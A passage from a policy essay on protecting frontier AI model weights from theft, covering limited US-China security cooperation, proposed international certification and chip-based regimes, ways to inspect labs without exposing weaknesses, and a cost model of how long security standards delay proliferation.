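A more serious objection is that better Chinese security would make China's progress harder for American intelligence to follow. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants the intelligence agencies to improve their collection on foreign AI development and find ways to monitor computing power without other countries' help. Both would be harder against a lab at SL5. American officials who could not tell how far China had got might also assume the worst and rush their own country's development.

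The effect on American interests depends heavily on the level of protection. If Chinese labs reached SL3 but not SL4, the United States would get much of the protection it wants against criminals and lose relatively little intelligence. North Korean hackers might still get in, though with more effort. Chinese officials could also work out why Americans were recommending SL3 and not SL4, and might reasonably suspect their motives. They would probably take the advice on stopping criminals and keep their plans for stopping the National Security Agency to themselves.

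The last objection is that helping to secure Chinese labs is pointless while Chinese companies publish the weights of strong models. This is largely right for a lab that publishes quickly. If a lab finishes a model in January and publishes it in March, perfect security would keep it from a gang for two months. If the lab never published it and no equally good open model appeared for a year, the same security would keep the gang from getting a model that good for twelve months. Security help therefore makes most sense for models that Chinese developers decide not to release. There may be more of these as models become better at hacking and biology, or if Beijing uses its new licences to hold some back.

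The case for limited help seems stronger than the case against it, mainly because the most useful kinds of help require little from the United States. A programme on the scale of Nunn-Lugar would make no sense, because China can easily pay for its own security, whereas Russia in the 1990s could not afford to guard its nuclear material. According to Asia Times, many Chinese commentators believe Washington sought AI talks because it feared losing the race, so they would probably see American money or equipment as an attempt at control.

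### Help that gives little away

Bucknall and colleagues examined how rivals could work together on AI safety research without harming themselves. They identified four dangers: the work might speed up AI everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by planting a back door in something the two sides build together. They concluded that methods of verification and shared protocols were probably the most suitable areas. Their subject was safety research and not protection against theft, but the same dangers can be used to compare kinds of security help:

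| Kind of help | What the rival might gain | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing general guidelines | Nothing that others cannot read | IAEA nuclear guidance |
| Workshops on problems such as insider threats | Some idea of how the other side's experts think | American nuclear security work with China |
| Joint tests on a dummy model at a special site | The attack methods that each side chooses to show | The training centre near Moscow |
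| Warnings about thefts and attacks | Clues to what the sender can detect | The incident channel agreed in September |
| Security equipment | Its design, or a way in for whoever made it | Alarms and cameras in Russia |
| Visits to working labs | Weak points, and perhaps training methods | Visits to Russian nuclear sites |

Published guidelines reveal the least, and the United States has already supplied some, since any Chinese engineer can read RAND's list of controls. IFP recommends that American agencies and research centres agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. It separately suggests using the dialogue with China to write guidelines for managing rapid advances in AI and to prepare ways of verifying them. It does not propose sharing the guidelines on weights with China, but the government could publish the general parts and keep the details of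 American defences secret.

Workshops would be the natural next step, and the United States and China have some experience of them. GAO reported in 2010 that political sensitivities had limited American nuclear security work in China to exchanges of good practice, training and demonstration projects, with no upgrades at nuclear sites. This was modest compared with the Russian programme, but a similar approach would suit AI quite well. Experts could discuss how to vet staff or divide access to a model among several people without describing any particular lab.

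Both sides would learn more from joint tests. Britain and America could let each other's teams attack real sites, but rivals would probably have to use a mock data centre, and the visiting team could hold back its best techniques. Such tests would not prove that real labs were secure, but the two rivals need to agree on what a good test looks like before either can verify the other's promises.

Equipment and visits are the worst options for now. Neither country would trust the other's hardware next to its most valuable models, just as Pakistan distrusted American locks. A visitor to a working lab could also learn things worth more than the security advice.

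The incident channel could be useful soonest. The two governments could agree that the theft of a dangerous model from an American or a Chinese lab counts as an incident. The government giving the warning would need to explain only what the model can do and how to recognise attacks that use it, not how the thief got in. Both governments would be reluctant to give such a warning, and might stay silent if they suspected each other of the theft. But if a criminal gang had the model, each would have good reason to want the warning. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and they could settle this definition there without waiting for a wider agreement on AI.

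## Proposals for an international security regime for AI labs

Governments have so far approached lab security through separate export rules, laws and declarations. Several researchers have designed fuller regimes, with a standard, inspectors and a penalty for staying out. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying countries and restricting trade with those that fail. The regime proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) relies on access to advanced chips. Mitch and colleagues designed three regimes for the United States alone, so the reasons given below for foreign states to join them are an extrapolation.

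| Design | Who sets the standard | Who inspects | What a refuser loses | Why a state would join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified countries | An international organisation, with national regulators | National regulators inspect firms; the organisation assesses the regulators | Trade in AI products, and possibly chips | To keep its access to members' markets |
| AI agency and chip agreement | An international agency | The agency, remotely at first and perhaps later on site | Advanced chips | To get chips and a share of AI's benefits |
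| Allied partnership | Mainly the US government | American security agencies | A place in the project | To use models it could not afford to build |
| Government mandate | A new institute in the US Commerce Department | The institute | Money, through fines, or the right to operate | To attract American data centres |
| Approval for government purchases | The US programme that approves cloud services | Private assessors | Government contracts | To help its companies sell to several governments |
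| Industry certification | A consortium of companies | Private auditors | A certificate and some reputation | To improve security without passing a law |

### Certifying countries and restricting their trade

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify governments, much as the Financial Action Task Force evaluates them. Each government would license large models, the companies that train them and large data centres. A company would have to show that its systems were secure, and a data centre would have to protect the models it held. The organisation would check whether the government had adopted these rules and could enforce them. A country without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but would still have to impose any penalties itself.

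The thresholds suggested in 2023 have quickly become outdated. A model would need a licence if its training took more than 10^24 operations. Even the EU's threshold, which is ten times higher, risks covering hundreds of models.

Members would refuse products whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and could also stop selling that country chips. Such penalties often fail because each government hopes another will bear the cost of imposing them. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making enforcement of the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a member that kept trading with an uncertified country could lose its own certificate. If one very large market left the regime, however, others might follow.

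The import ban would be hard to enforce. A customs officer inspecting a car cannot tell whether its designers used an uncertified model. The ban would also have little effect on a country that hosts foreign models but exports few AI products. Withholding chips would affect that country directly, so it is probably the more useful measure for lab security.

Civil aviation is one of the main precedents for proposals to create an international security regime for AI labs. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee their airlines and airports, and individual countries decide whose planes to admit. The United States also runs its own assessments and can bar airlines from countries whose oversight falls short. Worldwide accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft and navigation must explain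 much of this improvement, so the figures don't measure how much the audits contributed.

Banking is a closer parallel to the proposal. Trager and colleagues report that compliance with the FATF's 40 Recommendations rose from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022, though these figures measure countries' laws rather than what those laws achieved.

Certification would also give limited protection against the host government. The organisation could refuse to certify a country whose laws let the government seize models, but would struggle to detect a secret order.

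### An agency, a chip agreement and a shared lab

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor companies and data centres more directly. It would grow out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes, which would first test models, then agree on standards, then try remote monitoring and finally inspections. Belfield expects this to take years or decades. By comparison, the IAEA agreed on its model text for inspections only in the early 1970s, about thirteen years after its founding.

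The agency would get its power from a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would not sell large numbers of the most advanced AI chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. The agreement would need only a few members at first, because the supply chain runs mainly through the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a country could not stockpile them and then ignore the rules.

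This resembles the Diffusion Rule, but with a standard that several governments would write together and a way for any country to qualify.

Belfield acknowledges three risks. Excluded countries would have more reason to smuggle chips or build their own. Importers such as Saudi Arabia and the UAE might resent a system that divides countries into two classes. China might also see the agreement as hostile, although Belfield argues that it would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips. He thinks the agency would probably start without China, partly for fear of espionage, so that offer would be worth little at first.

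Under the proposed partnership, the United States and its allies would train frontier models together in American data centres, and American security agencies would handle guards, networks and vetting. Allies would share the costs, which could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Belfield compares this to the F-35 fighter programme, in which partners contributed money and received different levels of access, while the United States kept the most control.

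Training at one site would leave fewer places to guard. Belfield ranks the partnership above private labs for security but below a purely national project, because people from more countries would have access. The most damaging spy in the American atomic bomb project, Klaus Fuchs, was a British citizen. The partnership might also send finished weights to licensed organisations in member countries, and security would then depend again on the weakest site. Until private developers joined or stopped training frontier models, thieves could target them instead.

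### How the American regimes could cross borders

Mitch and colleagues expect the government mandate to produce the best security of their three regimes, at the highest cost. Congress would create an institute that could inspect developers, test their defences with simulated attacks and suspend their operations. The law could require an American developer to protect its weights everywhere, including in foreign data centres, but American inspectors would need the host country's permission to enter.

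The United States could instead accept inspections by a foreign regulator that it judged comparable, as it accepted Australian and British export controls under AUKUS. The regulator's country could then host American models without a second inspection. A foreign developer that did no business in America would remain outside the regime.

Under the second regime, only approved developers could sell to federal agencies. The rule would also apply to foreign companies that wanted federal contracts, and allied governments could require the same approval. To use invented figures, if security cost a developer $120 million a year and each government's contracts brought it $50 million in profit, at least three governments would have to require approval before the contracts covered the cost of security. A defence ministry could also use its contracts to protect military models, which the EU's AI Act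 excludes.

Industry certification would be the easiest to apply across borders, because a company in any country could join by contract. Swift's security programme works this way, but a bank can hardly do international business without Swift, whereas a developer could keep training models without a certificate. Certification would matter more if cloud companies refused to host uncertified developers. Members would also write their own rules, which Mitch and colleagues expect to make the standard weaker.

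All three regimes include outside checks, and there is good evidence that these are needed. The Pentagon once let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity. When auditors examined a sample of contractors in 2019, they found a lack of multifactor authentication and poor protection of sensitive information. American health officials found similar problems when they began auditing organisations that had assessed themselves. The Pentagon now requires independent assessments of many contractors.

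### Security in Amodei's plan

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Protection against theft is not one of the five, though an audit could include it. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

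An earlier Anthropic framework was more specific. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the framework included security requirements for weights and infrastructure. Companies would report serious security incidents to a federal agency within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator. The framework proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies couldn't choose the most lenient one. It would also let the authorities block risky models.

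A law like this would set a standard that other governments could match, but would give them no immediate reason to do so. Amodei also wants democratic governments to manage the pace of AI together, and the United States to work with China on safety while keeping US chip controls. Access to chips would therefore probably be the main incentive for foreign governments, as in Belfield's design.

### Inspecting a lab without exposing its weaknesses

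An inspector who finds a security flaw at an AI lab can report it, exploit it or tell someone else about it. If ten countries each sent a team to the same lab, ten governments might learn its weak points. Trager and colleagues note that some countries are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks of letting outsiders evaluate models, including theft of the model, hidden changes to it, stolen login details and access that continues after the evaluation ends. The study, which Google supported, was done with 39 experts and rates how serious each risk is for six kinds of access. The ratings are expert judgements, and the study leaves out government inspectors. A government inspector may be riskier than a private one, because an intelligence service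 could use what the inspector learns.

**National inspectors and peer evaluation.** Trager and colleagues propose that each country's regulator inspect its labs and that foreign assessors evaluate only the regulator. Other governments would learn whether the regulator was competent, but not where a particular lab was weak.

The standard itself could still reveal some secrets. If it suddenly lowered the number of training operations at which a model counts as dangerous, rivals could guess that someone had found a better training method. The IAEA faced a similar problem when governments gave it intelligence about secret nuclear sites. The agency restricted this intelligence to a few staff, punished leaks and let governments brief its director privately. Trager and colleagues cite research arguing that these protections led governments to share more.

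The FATF's record shows that governments will accept peer evaluation on a large scale and change their laws because of it, but not that national inspectors will be strict with a company their government wants to succeed.

Trusted governments could test AI labs' security by trying to break in, for example in joint exercises between Britain and the United States. These tests suit only close allies, because the testers end up with a working method of attack.

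There seem to be no published results from government attack tests on frontier labs. The nearest evidence is Hurel and colleagues' report that Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Companies will evidently let a government body examine valuable models, but the institute's work does not show how well anyone guards the buildings or networks that hold them.

**Staged access.** *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) describes three levels of access for people who test what models can do. At the first level, evaluators can only send the model requests and read its answers. At the second, they also see some of its internal calculations and receive substantial information about it. At the third, they have full access to its internals, can retrain it, and receive comprehensive information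 about it.

Giving evaluators more access makes their tests more accurate but also reveals more to them. At the second level of access, they may be able to work out the model's size and architecture from the probabilities it assigns to words. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, escorts, records of everything an evaluator opens, and rooms where people can read documents but not remove them.

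A security inspection could proceed in stages, so that most labs would never have to reveal everything. Inspectors might first read the lab's security plan, then interview staff and examine selected records on site, and attack a dummy model only if they still had doubts.

Evaluators already test models with limited access, though often under severe time pressure. Two outside groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such testing shows that companies can control what evaluators see, but it doesn't show that an inspector working under the same limits could find a serious security weakness. Amodei's embedded evaluators, by contrast, have access similar to an employee's, so they might notice much more, but a lab would need to vet them as carefully as its own staff.

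**Hardware attestation.** A chip can help to prove what software a machine is running without showing an inspector the model:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip.
2. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a short fingerprint of the software it loads.
3. The inspector sends a random number, and the chip uses its key to sign the number and the fingerprint together.
4. The inspector checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of an approved program.

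The random number stops the lab from replaying an old answer. If the approved program encrypts weights and limits outgoing data, the inspector has some evidence that those protections are switched on. Attestation does not detect sleeping guards or bribed administrators. Inspectors must also trust the chip's maker, which may be difficult for a government that distrusts American companies. Belfield suggests visiting a random selection of machines to check for tampering.

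A related method uses response times to check where a chip is. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip 1,000 kilometres farther away than declared takes at least 10 milliseconds longer to reply. The method might expose a smuggled chip but would not find stolen weights.

Ordinary computers already use secure hardware of this kind. Charnock and colleagues say such tools probably need to become more efficient and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale for large AI models. Using attestation in an international inspection system is still only a proposal.

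For now, national inspectors with peer evaluation look like the best basis for a regime, because governments have used that combination widely and it exposes the fewest secrets. Close allies could then use attack tests to check whether one another's regulators were too lenient.

### How long can a security standard buy time?

Even perfect inspections would not keep a dangerous capability scarce forever. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, models what happens after a developer first demonstrates such a capability. Better chips, better algorithms and wider knowledge reduce the cost of reproducing it, so more potential users find it worth acquiring. Eventually there may be more of them than governments can monitor, even if no one has weakened the rules.

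An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to reproduce at first and the cost halves every eight months, in line with past progress in algorithms. The wait for a given actor is:

months = 8 × log₂(initial cost ÷ what the actor would pay)

| What each actor would pay | Number of such actors | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 5 | 8 months |
| $100 million | 50 | 27 months |
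| $10 million | 2,000 | 53 months |

If governments can monitor 100 actors, they can handle the 55 who can afford the capability after 27 months. After 53 months, another 2,000 can afford it, which is too many to monitor. If costs halve every four months instead of every eight, both periods are half as long.

Export controls that doubled the cost would add eight months to every row. Theft of a training method can shorten these times. If a stolen method cut the cost tenfold, the first two groups could afford the capability at once, and the third after 27 months. A standard that protects only weights would therefore give governments much less time than it seemed to.

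Lab security prevents an actor from stealing the finished model instead of waiting until it can reproduce it. SL3 should stop operations costing up to about $1 million. In this example, a gang willing to spend that much would have to wait 80 months to reproduce the model. A state willing to spend $500 million would wait only eight months, so the expensive protections at SL4 and SL5 cause the shortest delays for the attackers they are meant to stop. Those months could still be valuable to defenders.

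The gang's wait will usually be much shorter than 80 months, because the best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier. The wait also ends early if another developer builds an equally capable model and fails to guard it. A standard can delay access by years only for capabilities that nobody publishes and that every lab that has them protects.

Sytsma recommends enforcement methods whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises. For example, supervising a few chipmakers should cost less than monitoring thousands of their customers. That approach works only while dangerous models need chips that those companies control. Belfield likewise warns that the chip-based designs would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or developers could spread training across many small sites.

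Sytsma would use the time to build defences and to control the other things an attacker needs to cause harm with an AI capability. Someone with a model that helps design a pathogen still needs biological materials and equipment, which governments can regulate. Hacking requires fewer scarce supplies, so defenders would have to use those months to find and repair vulnerable software.
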